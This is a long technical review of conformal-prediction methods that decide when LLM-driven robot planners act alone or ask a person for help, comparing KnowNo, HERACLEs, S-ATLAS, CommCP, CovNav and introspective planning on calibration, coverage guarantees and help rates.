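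These times cover only the labelling. The researchers used a computer to generate the 400 situations at random from lists they had written of possible environments, goals and instructions, so they didn't have to wait for real ones to occur. In the simulated tests, for example, a goal might be to put two blocks in the blue bowl, and the program picked one of several wordings, some of them vague. For "Put the Coke in the drawer", the program also chose the intended drawer at random.

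Each scenario comes with its goal, so the labeller looks up what the imaginary user wants instead of guessing. A labeller who guessed would tend to mark the most natural reading, which is probably also the one the model scores highest. The correct options would then seem to have high scores, the threshold would come out too high, and the robot would ask for help too rarely when the user meant something else.

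Some instructions have several right answers, as when a person asks for a cola and would accept either a Coke or a Pepsi. In these cases, Ren and colleagues compute the nonconformity score from the acceptable option with the highest confidence score. The guarantee covers that option, so the prediction set contains at least one acceptable option at the promised rate, but not necessarily all of them.

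For a robot in someone's home, Ren and colleagues imagine the user supplying the labels by interacting with the robot for a while and telling it what they intended. Only the user can label a preference such as where the oranges go, and the calibration scenarios would come from the home where the robot will work rather than from a researcher's list. But several hundred labelled interactions is a lot to ask of a household, and adding scenarios from other homes to reach that number would violate the assumption that all the scenarios come from one source.

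### When to calibrate again

The proof compares a new score with old ones, so the robot has to produce both in the same way. Different changes to the system call for different amounts of work:

- A new target success rate needs no new data. The builder takes a different rank from the same sorted list, as long as the list is long enough.
- A new scoring model or scoring prompt changes the confidence scores but not the options. The old labels remain correct, and the builder only has to run the 400 scenarios through the model again and sort the results. This applies, for example, if the model starts to reason before it answers.
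- A new prompt or model for writing the options changes what there is to label. A person has to go through the scenarios again, because option B may now be a different action. The same goes for a change in how the robot describes the scene, if the model writes different options as a result.

A company that hosts a language model can update it without the robot's owner doing anything, and the guarantee then no longer holds for the old threshold. Rerunning the stored scenarios takes few enough resources that a builder can do it after every update.

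Builders can also lose the guarantee while trying to improve the robot. Suppose a designer writes ten versions of the scoring prompt, calibrates each on the same 400 scenarios and keeps the one with the highest threshold, because it should lead to the fewest questions. That prompt may be better, but its threshold may also be high because these particular scenarios happened to suit it, so coverage is no longer certain to reach the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues show this in a similar exercise, where the designer chooses between two models based on their calibration errors.

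The loss of coverage depends on how similar the prompts are. If all ten were equally good and their scores were independent, each would average 85% coverage at the uncorrected rank, but the chosen prompt would average only about 82%. In practice, the scores of ten prompts on the same scenarios would be strongly related, so the loss should be smaller. Comparing the prompts on scenarios not used for calibration avoids the loss altogether but requires more labelling.

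## Deciding whether to act or ask, over one step and many

Once builders have a threshold, the robot carries out an action that is alone in its prediction set and otherwise asks a person.

Suppose the threshold is 0.21. In the scene with the two bowls, the microwave options score 0.44 and 0.41 and no other option reaches the threshold, so the robot asks. The gap between the two scores doesn't affect this decision. With a threshold of 0.42, the robot would microwave the plastic bowl without asking, although that option leads by only 0.03. With a threshold of 0.45, the prediction set would be empty.

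### Turning a set into a question

The simplest way for the robot to ask for help is to show the person the options in its set and let them pick one. Ren and colleagues often turned the set into an ordinary question instead. In the food-sorting task, for example, a simple rule turned a set containing "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate" into "Do you like peanut butter or not?" In the kitchen, and in tests with a two-armed robot, they had the language model write the question from the set. In one of the two-armed tests, the person wanted a mango but didn't say which side of the table they were on, and each arm could reach only part of the table. The options differed in which arm would pick up the mango, but the person could answer more easily if the robot asked where they were standing.

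Calibration covers the set of options but not the wording of the question. If the set contains three options and the model's question mentions only two, the person may be unable to give the right answer even though it was in the set. Builders can guard against this by listing all the options in the set below the question.

### Empty sets, wrong sets and unlisted actions

Five scores that add up to 1 can't all be below 0.20, so a threshold of 0.20 or lower never produces an empty set. At 0.21, an empty set requires five nearly equal scores, each between 0.16 and 0.21. Empty sets are more likely with an accurate model and a modest target, because the threshold may then be above 0.5. Two options can't both reach a threshold that high, so every set contains one option or none.

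Under KnowNo's rule, the robot asks for help when the prediction set is empty. The person can normally pick the right action from the set or halt the robot, but with an empty set they can only halt it. The coverage guarantee still holds because it already counts an empty set as one that lacks the correct action. A builder could do better by showing the person all five options whenever the set is empty. Adding options can't lower coverage, so the target would still be met.

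A set can also contain only wrong actions. In the scene with the rotten item, throwing away the sponge scored 0.20, below the threshold of 0.21. If the person had meant the sponge, the robot would have composted the apple without asking. If the set contains two or more wrong actions, the robot asks, and the person can stop it. Both outcomes count towards the 15% of failures that an 85% target allows, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many of those failures happen without the robot asking.

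If "an option not listed here" is the only option in the set, the robot still has to ask, because it has no action to carry out. Like any other option, the unlisted one must reach the threshold to enter the set. In the earlier Coke example, the user might want the middle drawer, which none of the four actions mentions. If the unlisted option scores 0.10, it falls below the threshold, and the robot either asks the user to choose between the wrong drawers or opens one of them.

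### From coverage to plan success

The coverage guarantee concerns the set, while the user cares about the action. KnowNo's proof connects them in one step: whenever the set contains the correct action, the robot either carries it out or asks a person who, by assumption, picks it. Therefore:

P(plan success) ≥ P(correct action in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

Ren and colleagues state the result as a task completion rate, which also requires the robot to carry out each chosen action without mishap.

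If the person can only pick an action from the set or halt the robot, plan success equals coverage. Plan success can be higher if the person may also name an action the robot didn't offer. Suppose coverage is 85% and, out of 100 scenarios, the robot asks for help in 6 of the 15 that aren't covered. If the person supplies the missing action each time, plan success rises to 91%, and the robot fails only in the other 9 scenarios, where it acts without asking.

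The proof doesn't depend on the size of the set, so a robot that always asks about every option also meets any target. We can therefore learn little about a planner from a high success rate unless we also know its help rate. A high help rate can be appropriate. Ren and colleagues gave the two-armed robot only ambiguous instructions, and it asked for help in 92% of scenarios, nearly all of which called for it.

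### When several actions would do

When a person would accept either a Coke or a Pepsi, calibration uses the one with the higher score. If the Coke scores 0.55 and the Pepsi 0.30, using the Pepsi would raise the nonconformity score from 0.45 to 0.70 and lower the threshold for no benefit. The guarantee still holds because labellers apply the same rule to every scenario. If the scenarios are independent draws from one source, then the pairs of each scenario and its highest-scoring acceptable action are too, so the rank argument applies to them.

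In one of Ren and colleagues' kitchen scenarios, the user asked for a bag of chips, and any of the three on the counter (jalapeño, multigrain and rice) would do. The prediction set contained only the multigrain chips, so the robot picked them up without asking. In this case, the model's bias towards one option avoided an unnecessary question. A model that divided its confidence evenly might have scored each bag at about 0.3, and the robot would have asked the user to choose. The letter scores have to add up to 1, so they can't all be high even when all three options are right. Ren and colleagues' formal result for several acceptable actions still guarantees the success rate, but no longer guarantees the smallest average set size.

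### Plans of several steps

Sorting food onto two plates takes several decisions, and the model makes each one after the robot has carried out the previous one. The rank argument needs exchangeable cases, but the steps of a plan depend on each other, because the second prompt includes the first action and the robot has already changed the scene. Errors may also share a cause, since a model that misjudges a user's taste in one food is likely to misjudge it in similar foods.

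Longer plans would be less likely to succeed even without this dependence. If each of five steps independently had an 85% chance of success, the whole plan would succeed only 0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of the time. For the plan to succeed 85% of the time, each step would have to succeed with probability 0.85^(1/5) ≈ 0.968, so it could fail about 3.2% of the time. With ten steps, each could fail only about 1.6% of the time.

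A builder who can't assume that errors at different steps are independent could split the allowed 15% failure rate equally across the five steps, giving each 3%. This always meets the target, because the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the five chances. But it is stricter than necessary if errors cluster. In the extreme case, the model fails at all five steps in the same 15% of scenarios and only in those, so each step could have a 15% failure rate and the plan would still meet its target. Ren and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier robotics work that added up the chances of failure.

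Their own method calibrates whole plans. Builders draw scenarios as before, but label the correct action at every step and give each sequence a single score, the lowest confidence the model gave to any of its correct actions. If those actions scored 0.92, 0.35 and 0.71, the sequence scores 0.35 and its nonconformity score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The sequences come from separately drawn scenarios, so they are exchangeable even though the steps within them are not. Builders then sort the nonconformity scores and pick the threshold by the same rank as before. The threshold reflects how much the errors cluster, because each sequence counts once however many of its steps have low scores.

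The lowest score also lets the robot build its sets one step at a time. In use, the robot has to choose its first action before it knows what the second prompt will contain. With the lowest score, this causes no difficulty:

lowest score in the sequence ≥ threshold ⇔ every score in the sequence ≥ threshold

The robot can apply the same threshold at each step, and the correct sequence is covered exactly when every step's set contains the correct action. Multiplying the scores would prevent the robot from deciding one step at a time. For example, under a rule that kept sequences with a product of at least 0.2, a first action scoring 0.3 would be kept if the next action scored 0.9 but dropped if it scored 0.5. The robot would have to decide on the first action before knowing the next score.

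In the labelled sequences, each prompt follows from correct earlier actions, whereas a robot in use might have made a mistake. But as long as each set contains the correct action, the robot takes that action, either alone or with a person's help, so its next prompt matches the one in the labelled sequence. The prompts can differ only after a set lacks the correct action, and that scenario already counts as a failure under the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens next, so a robot that has made a mistake may continue without asking for help in a situation that the calibration data didn't include.

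Longer plans also lead to more questions. Suppose the correct action's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently at each step. An 85% target then gives a threshold of 0.15 for a one-step plan and 0.032 for a five-step plan. In the bowl scene, only the two microwave options would pass a threshold of 0.15, but recycling the plastic bowl (0.08) and the unlisted option (0.04) would also pass 0.032. A longer plan is also more likely to be interrupted at least once. In Ren and colleagues' food-sorting tests, the robot asked at 58% of steps but in 92% of trials.

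When plans differ in length, the guaranteed rate is an average over short and long plans. Under the same assumptions, if half the plans have two steps and half have ten, a single threshold set for 85% overall gives about 94% for the short plans and 75% for the long ones. A user who mostly gives the robot long tasks should calibrate on long tasks.

### Choosing among correct sequences

A robot asked to pick up three blocks in any order has six correct sequences. For calibration, builders reduce these to one by choosing the highest-scoring acceptable block at each step, given the blocks already chosen. The result might be blue, yellow, green.

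When the robot is in use, the first set may contain both the blue and the yellow block. A person who doesn't mind the order might say "yellow". That answer is correct, but the next prompt describes a table without the yellow block, while the labelled sequence continued from a table without the blue one. The guarantee applies only if the person picks the acceptable option with the highest score, so Ren and colleagues rank the options by score and ask the person to choose the highest acceptable one. The problem doesn't arise when the robot acts without asking, because the only action in a set always has the highest score.

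This is a strange thing to ask of someone at home, and a natural question such as "Which block first?" would not show them the ranking. The harm is probably small when the alternatives are as similar as coloured blocks. It could be larger if one acceptable choice led to a much harder second step than the other.

### HERACLEs: trying another sub-task first

*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of questions by giving the language model shorter problems. In its system, HERACLEs, a person writes the mission as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for what has to happen and in what order. The formula's basic parts are sub-tasks described in ordinary words. One mission is to deliver a pen to location D only after delivering either a drink or an apple to location E.

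A conventional planning program, called the symbolic planner, reads the formula and picks the next sub-task. The language model then chooses the robot's actions for that sub-task from a fixed list, and a threshold calibrated on whole missions determines which actions enter the prediction set. In the example, the symbolic planner picks the drink first, but the prediction set contains both going to location A and going to location D. The robot asks the symbolic planner for another sub-task before involving a person, gets the apple, and continues. If no other sub-task would advance the mission, the robot shows its prediction set to a person, who picks an action or halts the robot.

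Switching sub-tasks avoids a question when the formula lets the robot do either one, as with the drink and the apple. If the mission requires both, switching may only postpone the question. In one demonstration, the robot had to bring a drink to the same place twice, with water and Coke available. The prediction set contained a trip to each, and the symbolic planner had no other sub-task available, so a person had to choose. The robot also switches sub-tasks when obstacles block its way. In another demonstration, it couldn't reach one can of Coke and fetched the other without asking anyone.

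Wang and colleagues tested HERACLEs on 111 simulated missions, 71 of which combined four to six sub-tasks. For each mission they drew 20 calibration sequences, and they repeated the whole test 100 times. They also ran KnowNo on the same data, with each mission written in ordinary language. They don't specify whether the help rates below are shares of steps or of missions.

| Language model | Target | Mission success, HERACLEs | Help rate, HERACLEs | Help rate, KnowNo |
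|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 90% | 93.3% | 9% | 81% |
| Llama 2-13B | 95% | 97.2% | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3-8B | 90% | 91% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3-8B | 95% | 98.1% | 24% | 71% |

Most of the difference seems to come from splitting up the mission. Wang and colleagues wrote the same mission, delivering four objects in any order, as four alternative formulas. With a separate sub-task for each object, the help rate was 10%. Merging two deliveries into one sub-task raised it to 35%, merging three raised it to 50%, and merging all four raised it to 85%. In that last case, the symbolic planner has nothing to split and HERACLEs works essentially like KnowNo. The increase is steep, though each figure averages only ten trials.

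So HERACLEs asks fewer questions during the mission but requires more work beforehand, because someone has to write the formula. A mission with four deliveries, one of which has to come before another, takes four sub-tasks and ten logical operators. Wang and colleagues count 16 basic statements and 46 operators for the same mission in conventional temporal logic. The HERACLEs formula is easier to write, but it is still far from what most people would say to a household robot.

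### Teams of robots

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can choose among 28 actions, two robots have 28² = 784 joint actions and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) avoids scoring all of these by having the robots choose in turn. In its system, S-ATLAS, each robot's prompt includes the choices that the others have already made, and its language model scores only that robot's 28 actions, so fifteen robots need 420 scores at each time step. A user can also see which robot is unsure, which a set of joint actions wouldn't show.

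Calibration for several robots works as it does for one robot with a longer plan. Three robots over nine time steps make 27 decisions, and the lowest of the 27 scores becomes the score for the whole sequence. If the decisions failed independently, a 90% target would allow each one to fail only about 0.4% of the time. Many of them should be easy, though, such as staying idle once the work is done.

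KnowNo's method of having the model generate a few options for one robot worked poorly when each option had to cover a whole team. When GPT-3.5 wrote four options, at least one was valid at 95% of planning steps for one robot, 85% for two, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Asking for ten options instead of four didn't help the three-robot team. For larger teams, "an option not listed here" would usually be the right answer, so a person would have to work out what every robot should do.

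Wang and colleagues tested S-ATLAS on 110 simulated household missions with up to fifteen robots. With GPT-3.5, the robots' plans were correct in 94.6% of missions when the target was 90%, and in 96.6% when it was 95%. The robots asked for help with 4.4% of decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. Over 27 decisions, even the 4.4% rate averages more than one question per mission. With the much weaker Llama 2-7B, the help rates rose to 25% and 40%.

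They also compared S-ATLAS with a planner that scored all 784 joint actions of two robots. With Llama 2-7B and a target of 80%, S-ATLAS had a help rate of 16% and the joint planner 62%. The rates may not be directly comparable, because the joint planner decides for both robots at once. If S-ATLAS asked independently for each robot, it would ask for at least one at about 29% of time steps, still less than half the joint planner's rate. S-ATLAS took 3 minutes to make a plan, and the joint planner took 23.

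If an S-ATLAS robot has more than one action in its set, the whole team can choose again in a different order before the robot asks a person. The user decides how many new orders the team may try. In one mission, a water bottle was inside a closed fridge, so going to the bottle and going to the fridge led to the same place. The first robot's set contained both actions, and there was no need to ask a person to pick between them. When another robot chose first, its set contained only going to the fridge. Wang and colleagues tried one reordering in each of five missions with uncertain robots, and it removed the uncertainty in two of them.

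They argue that reordering keeps the guarantee because the calibration sequences can also contain different orders. That would be true if the order were drawn at random, but the team keeps an order because it produced sets with one action, and some of those actions are wrong. Suppose that at one decision the set contains only the right action in 80% of scenarios, only a wrong action in 5%, and several actions including the right one in 15%. If the robot asks a person in the last case, it chooses correctly 95% of the time. If the team instead keeps reordering until only one action is left, with the same odds each time, it chooses correctly in 80/85, or 94.1%, of scenarios. The loss is small in this example, but it puts the rate below the guaranteed 95%. The tests of mission success didn't use reordering, so they don't show how large the loss is in practice. Switching sub-tasks in HERACLEs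 raises the same concern, although its measured success rates stayed above target.

Both planners also lack a rule for an empty prediction set. Their algorithms ask for help only when the set contains more than one action, on the assumption that the highest-scoring action is always included. If that action's score is below the threshold, the set is empty, and the robot has no action to take and no instruction to ask for help. Long sequences lower the threshold, so empty sets are probably rare.

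### Consulting another robot or reasoning longer

KnowNo's proof assumes a helper who picks the right action whenever the prediction set contains it. A person who knows the goal can do this, but a second robot or a longer chain of reasoning may fail to. Systems that replace the person can still benefit from calibration, but coverage no longer guarantees success.

*CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that search a house together to answer questions such as "Where is the red bear cushion?" Each robot sends the others requests naming the objects it is looking for. When a robot sees an object, its language model classifies it as the one its partner is looking for, something likely to be near that one, or irrelevant. A calibrated threshold on the probability of that classification determines whether the object goes into a message. The robots exchange messages throughout the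 search, whatever the size of the prediction set.

Two robots using CommCP finished their questions in 445 seconds on average, compared with 594 for robots that explored by a simple rule and didn't communicate. Without the threshold, communicating robots did about as well as a similar pair that explored independently, because they followed misleading messages to the wrong rooms. The threshold evidently helps, but it works differently from KnowNo's, which is set low enough for nearly all correct answers to pass. Zhang and colleagues describe a threshold at an upper quantile of the calibration scores, which only the most confident judgements reach. This keeps distracting messages out but doesn't ensure that most useful ones get through.

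In *CovNav* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the robot responds to uncertainty by reasoning longer, without asking a person. It searches an unfamiliar home for an object such as a bed, and a small onboard language model answers whether the object is likely to be near each thing the robot sees. If the prediction set contains only "yes" or only "no", the robot uses the quick answer. If it contains both or neither, the same model reasons step by step and the robot uses the new answer.

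The researchers compared this with two versions of the system that each used only one mode. The table gives the share of searches in which the robot found the object, out of 100 in each of three collections of simulated homes.

| Version | Gibson | HM3D v1 | HM3D v2 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answers only | 72.5% | 51.5% | 69.8% | 0.63 s |
| CovNav | 79.5% | 62.8% | 78.5% | 0.72 s |
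| Always reasoning | 83.1% | 64.2% | 82.5% | 3.40 s |

CovNav used reasoning on 12.4% of queries but achieved between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the gain from always reasoning. A version that switched at random used reasoning on 53% of queries and did worse than CovNav in all three collections, so the prediction sets help identify the queries that need more reasoning.

The conformal guarantee is weak here, however, because Wu and colleagues set the error rate at 0.5, so the set only has to contain the right answer half the time. At that setting, if the model usually gives the right answer a score above 0.5, the threshold is also above 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, so they can't both reach the threshold, and a set counts as uncertain only when it is empty. In effect, the model reasons longer whenever its higher score is below a cut-off taken from labelled data. With a fixed cut-off of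 0.5, the model reasoned longer on 10.1% of queries and its success rates were within two points of CovNav's, a difference too small to mean much with 100 searches.

Longer reasoning suits CovNav's questions because they are about where things usually are in a home, which the model can often work out. Reasoning can't reveal which of two drinks a person wants. A robot could reason first and ask a person only if the prediction set still contained several actions. To keep the guarantee, builders would have to run this procedure on every calibration scenario and compute the threshold from the scores after reasoning.

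## Introspective planning

In introspective planning, the language model reasons about each instruction before the robot builds its prediction set. Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton University presented the method in *Introspective Planning* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Unlike simple step-by-step prompting, the method adds similar worked examples to the prompt from a store called the knowledge base.

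### Building and using the knowledge base

The builder fills the knowledge base before anyone uses the robot. For each scenario, the model writes candidate actions as in KnowNo, and a person marks every action that would satisfy the instruction. The model then receives the scene, the candidate actions and the person's marks, and writes a short explanation of why the marked actions are right. Justifying a known answer is easier than finding one, so these explanations should contain fewer mistakes than reasoning the model writes without seeing the marks.

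In one stored case, the instruction is "Put the bowl on the cooktop, please", and the scene contains a metal bowl and a plastic bowl. A person marks the metal bowl as the only valid choice, and the model generates the explanation that plastic isn't safe for direct heating on a cooktop. The system indexes the case by an embedding of the instruction, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

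Now suppose a person says "Please bake some cookies for me!" in a kitchen with an oven and three trays, one glass, one metal and one plastic. The robot handles the request in five steps:

1. The system computes the embedding of the new instruction and retrieves the cases with the most similar ones. The prompts that Liang and colleagues published contain three cases each. Here, one of the retrieved cases is the bowl on the cooktop.
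2. With these cases in the prompt, the model writes four candidate actions: putting each of the three trays in the oven, and turning on the oven with no tray inside. The fifth option is "an option not listed here".
3. The model explains which options fit the request. It writes that the plastic tray is unsuitable for direct heating, but the glass and metal trays are both valid.
4. A further prompt includes this explanation and asks for the letter of the correct option. The metal tray scores 0.58, the glass tray 0.32, the plastic tray 0.04 and the other two options 0.03 each.
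5. The threshold is 0.15, so the prediction set contains the metal and glass trays, and the robot asks which one to use.

The search compares only the instructions, not the scenes. For "Put the ipad in the microwave for drying", it found requests to dry a shirt in a microwave, warm up food in one, and put a bowl in one. The shirt request was the most useful because its stored explanation describes it as unsafe and gives the unlisted option as the answer. The model reached the same conclusion about the iPad.

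Two examples with a target of 85% show how the explanations change the prediction sets. Asked to "Bring me the sponge" with a clean and a dirty sponge on the counter, KnowNo kept only the clean one and would have fetched it without asking. Introspective planning kept both. Asked to put "the bowl" on the stove, KnowNo kept the metal bowl, the plastic bowl and the unlisted option, while introspective planning kept only the metal bowl. Changing KnowNo's threshold couldn't correct both errors, because adding the dirty sponge would require a lower threshold and removing the plastic bowl would require a higher one.

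### Why better reasoning raises the threshold

Calibration works as in KnowNo, except that the model writes an explanation for each calibration scenario before scoring its options. If the explanations are good, the correct actions get higher scores, so the nonconformity scores fall and the threshold rises.

In the earlier example with 19 calibration scenarios and a target of 80%, the threshold was the fourth-lowest confidence score of a correct action. The four lowest were 0.04, 0.12, 0.21 and 0.30, so the threshold was 0.30. If explanations raised the last three to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 and left the other 16 scores unchanged, the four lowest would be 0.04, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.47, and the threshold would rise to 0.47. The scenario at 0.04 does not keep the threshold low, because an 80% target allows for a few scenarios in which the model is badly wrong.

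The sets also shrink because the scores of the five options add up to 1, so an explanation that raises the correct action's score lowers the total score of the wrong ones. Once the model has written that metal doesn't belong in a microwave, the plastic bowl's score might rise from 0.44 to 0.80 and the metal bowl's fall from 0.41 to 0.08. The metal bowl then drops out of the set even at the old threshold.

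Explanations can't do this for instructions that are really ambiguous, where the best outcome for calibration is for the model to split its probability evenly between the options. Suppose the person is equally likely to want the glass tray or the metal tray, but the model gives one of them 0.90 and the other 0.08. The intended tray then scores 0.08 about half the time, and enough scenarios like this would lower the threshold to about that level.

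### Keeping stored cases out of the calibration set

A builder who uses the same scenarios for the knowledge base and for calibration risks setting the threshold too high. Suppose the bowl on the cooktop is in both. When the system looks for cases similar to this calibration scenario, the closest match is the scenario itself, with the right answer and the reasons for it. The model can copy the answer and might give it 0.98. A new instruction has no such match, so its correct action might get only 0.60. If many calibration scenarios match themselves, the threshold could be 0.70, and the robot would leave out correct actions far more often than the user agreed to. The calibration scenarios are in the knowledge base and the new scenario isn't, so they are not exchangeable and the rank argument fails.

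Hiding each scenario's own entry during calibration would remove the worst of the problem. But each calibration scenario would still help explain the others, so the standard proof wouldn't cover this arrangement either. Using separate scenarios for calibration would avoid the problem entirely.

Liang and colleagues describe a "calibration or training dataset" of 400 examples but don't specify whether the stored cases were also the calibration scenarios. Their results don't suggest severe data leakage. With the target at 85%, the introspective sets contained the intended action at least as often as KnowNo's in all four comparisons they published, and KnowNo has no knowledge base, so it can't have this problem. Still, anyone copying the method should use separate examples for the knowledge base and for calibration.

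Introspective planning need not take many more labels. The researchers tested it on two collections of kitchen scenarios: Mobile Manipulation, which resembles the one Ren and colleagues used, and Safe Mobile Manipulation, which adds hazards such as ovens, plastic trays and electronic devices. About 100 stored cases were enough for the first, and storing more than 200 brought little further gain in either. A builder with 400 labelled scenarios could store 200 and calibrate on the other 200. To guarantee 85% with 99% confidence, the builder would have to calibrate at 90.5%, compared with 89.0% if all 400 were used for calibration. The stored cases do need fuller labels, because a person has to mark every valid action.

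### Measures, and what the help rate hides

In these tests, success means that the set contains the action the user wanted. This is plan success with a person who always picks correctly when asked. Help rates are shares of scenarios. Liang and colleagues add several measures:

- The exact set rate is the share of scenarios in which the set contains all the valid actions and nothing else.
- The overask rate is the share of clear instructions on which the robot asks anyway.
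- The overstep rate concerns the scenarios in which the planner is certain. It is the share of these in which it is wrong to be.
- The non-compliant contamination rate is the share of sets with at least one action that doesn't fit the instruction.
- The unsafe contamination rate is the share of sets with at least one potentially unsafe action.

The Mobile Manipulation results with OpenAI's GPT-4 show why the help rate alone isn't enough to compare planners. KnowNo asked for help in 72.0% of tests and the calibrated introspective planner in 60.5%, which looks like a moderate reduction, and both had a plan success rate of 83.0%. The published overask rates are all consistent with 63 of the 200 test instructions being clear, so we can work out roughly how many of each planner's questions were about clear instructions. The last column is for a planner that lists the valid actions itself, without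 conformal prediction.

| Outcome in 200 scenarios | KnowNo | Introspective, calibrated | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about a clear instruction | 30 of 63 | 2 of 63 | 2 of 63 |
| Asked about another instruction | 114 of 137 | 119 of 137 | 135 of 137 |
| Certain of one action | 56 | 79 | 63 |
| Wrongly certain | 21 | 20 | 2 |

The calibrated introspective planner asked 28 fewer needless questions than KnowNo and 5 more about instructions with several valid actions. The help rate shows only the net drop of 23 questions.

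The overstep rate can also be misleading. It fell from 37.5% with KnowNo to 25.3% with calibrated introspective planning because the planner was certain more often, while the number of confident errors barely changed, from 21 to 20. The number of errors matters more to someone worried about a robot doing the wrong thing without asking, and by that measure calibrated introspective planning was no safer than KnowNo.

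Even the exact set rate can be higher when the robot asks some unnecessary questions. When a person would accept either a Coke or a Pepsi, a set with both drinks is exact, but it makes the robot ask a question that the person presumably doesn't care about. The overask rate doesn't count this question as overasking, because more than one action is valid.

### Results on Safe Mobile Manipulation

For the main comparison, the researchers calibrated on 400 scenarios and tested on another 200. They set a target of 85% and, like Ren and colleagues, allowed a 1% chance of a bad calibration set. Only KnowNo and the calibrated introspective planner used conformal prediction. Retrieval-Q-CoT is an earlier method that also retrieves stored explanations, but its model writes them without being given the right answers. All figures are percentages.

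| Model and planner | Success | Help rate | Overask | Overstep | Exact set | Non-compliant option | Unsafe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 | 51.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4, introspective, calibrated | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 | 27.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4, Retrieval-Q-CoT, direct | 88.0 | 65.0 | 2.6 | 26.1 | 81.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4, introspective, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
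| GPT-3.5, KnowNo | 84.5 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 27.3 | 10.0 | 83.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5, introspective, calibrated | 85.0 | 71.5 | 9.0 | 26.3 | 51.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5, Retrieval-Q-CoT, direct | 66.0 | 54.0 | 3.8 | 55.4 | 47.0 | 24.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-3.5, introspective, direct | 91.0 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 80.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |

With GPT-4, KnowNo asked for help on about half of the clear instructions, compared with about one in sixteen for the calibrated introspective planner. With the weaker GPT-3.5, KnowNo asked for help almost every time, and only a tenth of its prediction sets were exact. Adding explanations lowered the help rate by more than 22 percentage points.

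With GPT-3.5, the introspective planner asked for help less often than KnowNo but made more confident errors, which can't be seen from the success rates. KnowNo acted alone in 12 of the 200 scenarios and made about 3 confident errors, while the introspective planner acted alone in 57 and made about 15. Each planner failed in roughly 30 scenarios in total, so the explanations seem to have moved many of the failures from cases where the robot asks for help, and a person can stop it, to cases where it acts alone.

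Comparing introspective planning with Retrieval-Q-CoT shows how much the human labels help, since the two methods differ mainly in whether the model had the right answers when it wrote the stored explanations. Having the answers raised GPT-4's exact set rate from 81.5% to 93.0% and GPT-3.5's success rate from 66.0% to 91.0%. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to misleading explanations that the model wrote without the answers. On these scenarios, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with such explanations than with a few fixed examples and no retrieval, which gave 69.5% success.

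On Mobile Manipulation with GPT-4, KnowNo's run cost $4.80, Retrieval-Q-CoT's $8.90 and direct introspective planning's $9.80. Introspective planning produced about three times as much text as KnowNo (104,000 tokens compared with 35,000), and a robot has to wait for that text before it moves. In a kitchen, the delay is probably less of a nuisance than needless questions.

### Asking the model for the set directly

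The best planner in the table doesn't use conformal prediction. After retrieving similar cases and writing its explanation, the model lists the options it considers valid. The robot acts if the list has one option and asks for help if it has more. With GPT-4, these lists contained the intended action in 96.5% of scenarios and were exact in 93.0%, and the robot never asked about a clear instruction. With the same model and kind of explanation, the calibrated version included the intended action in 87.5% of scenarios and was exact in 58.0%.

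Some of the difference in success comes from the calibrated planner's 85% target. A higher target would have reduced its failures but led to more questions. Its help rate was only 4.5 points below the direct planner's, so at equal success rates it would probably have asked for help more often than the direct planner.

The last prompt is a more likely reason that so few of the calibrated sets were exact, since the target doesn't explain it. In the cookie example, the model has just written that the glass and metal trays are both valid, and it must then answer the next prompt with a single letter. It has to favour one tray, and how strongly it does so varies from scene to scene. A valid action might score 0.10 in one scene while an invalid one scores 0.12 in another, and no single threshold can keep the first and drop the second. The direct planner avoids this problem by using the list itself.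 Liang and colleagues report a related limitation, which is that their calibration treats the options as mutually exclusive.

"Introspective Planning" defends the calibrated version on the grounds that direct prediction doesn't guarantee success. The method alone doesn't, but a builder can get a guarantee for a direct planner by testing it. The GPT-4 planner failed in 7 of 200 test scenarios. If those scenarios were drawn independently from the setting where the robot will work, and nobody used them to tune or choose the planner, a standard calculation gives a true success rate above about 92% with 99% confidence. This guarantee is stronger than the calibrated version's 85% and rests on much the same assumptions. It also takes fewer labelled scenarios than the 400 used for calibration, although the knowledge base needs some of its own.

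Calibration lets the builder choose a target success rate, which testing alone does not. The builder can raise the target if the calibration set is large enough. The direct planner has no such setting, so a user who needs 99% success can't adjust it to reach that rate.

Calibration also protects against a weak model or a bad prompt. In the Safe Mobile Manipulation tests, the calibrated planners succeeded 84.5% to 87.5% of the time, whichever model they used, while the direct planners ranged from 44.0% to 96.5%. Auto-CoT, which prompts the model with varied examples of its own reasoning, had the lowest rate. It had reached 85.5% with GPT-4, so changing the model nearly halved its success rate. Recalibration would have corrected this drop, which a test could only have revealed.

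For a user who is content with an 85% success rate, though, the direct introspective planner seems better on this evidence, provided the builder tests it on fresh scenarios and repeats the test whenever the model changes. The case for calibration is strongest when the tested success rate is below what the user needs, or when users of the same robot need different rates.

### Calibrating whole sets of valid actions

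Liang and colleagues tried combining the two approaches by calibrating the model's lists instead of its single letters, using GPT-4 Turbo on Mobile Manipulation. They treated each possible set of options as one answer, so five options give 31 possible answers, not counting the empty set. They asked the model whether a given set included all the valid options, with instructions to answer "Y" only if the set matched them exactly and "N" if it contained an invalid option or left out a valid one.

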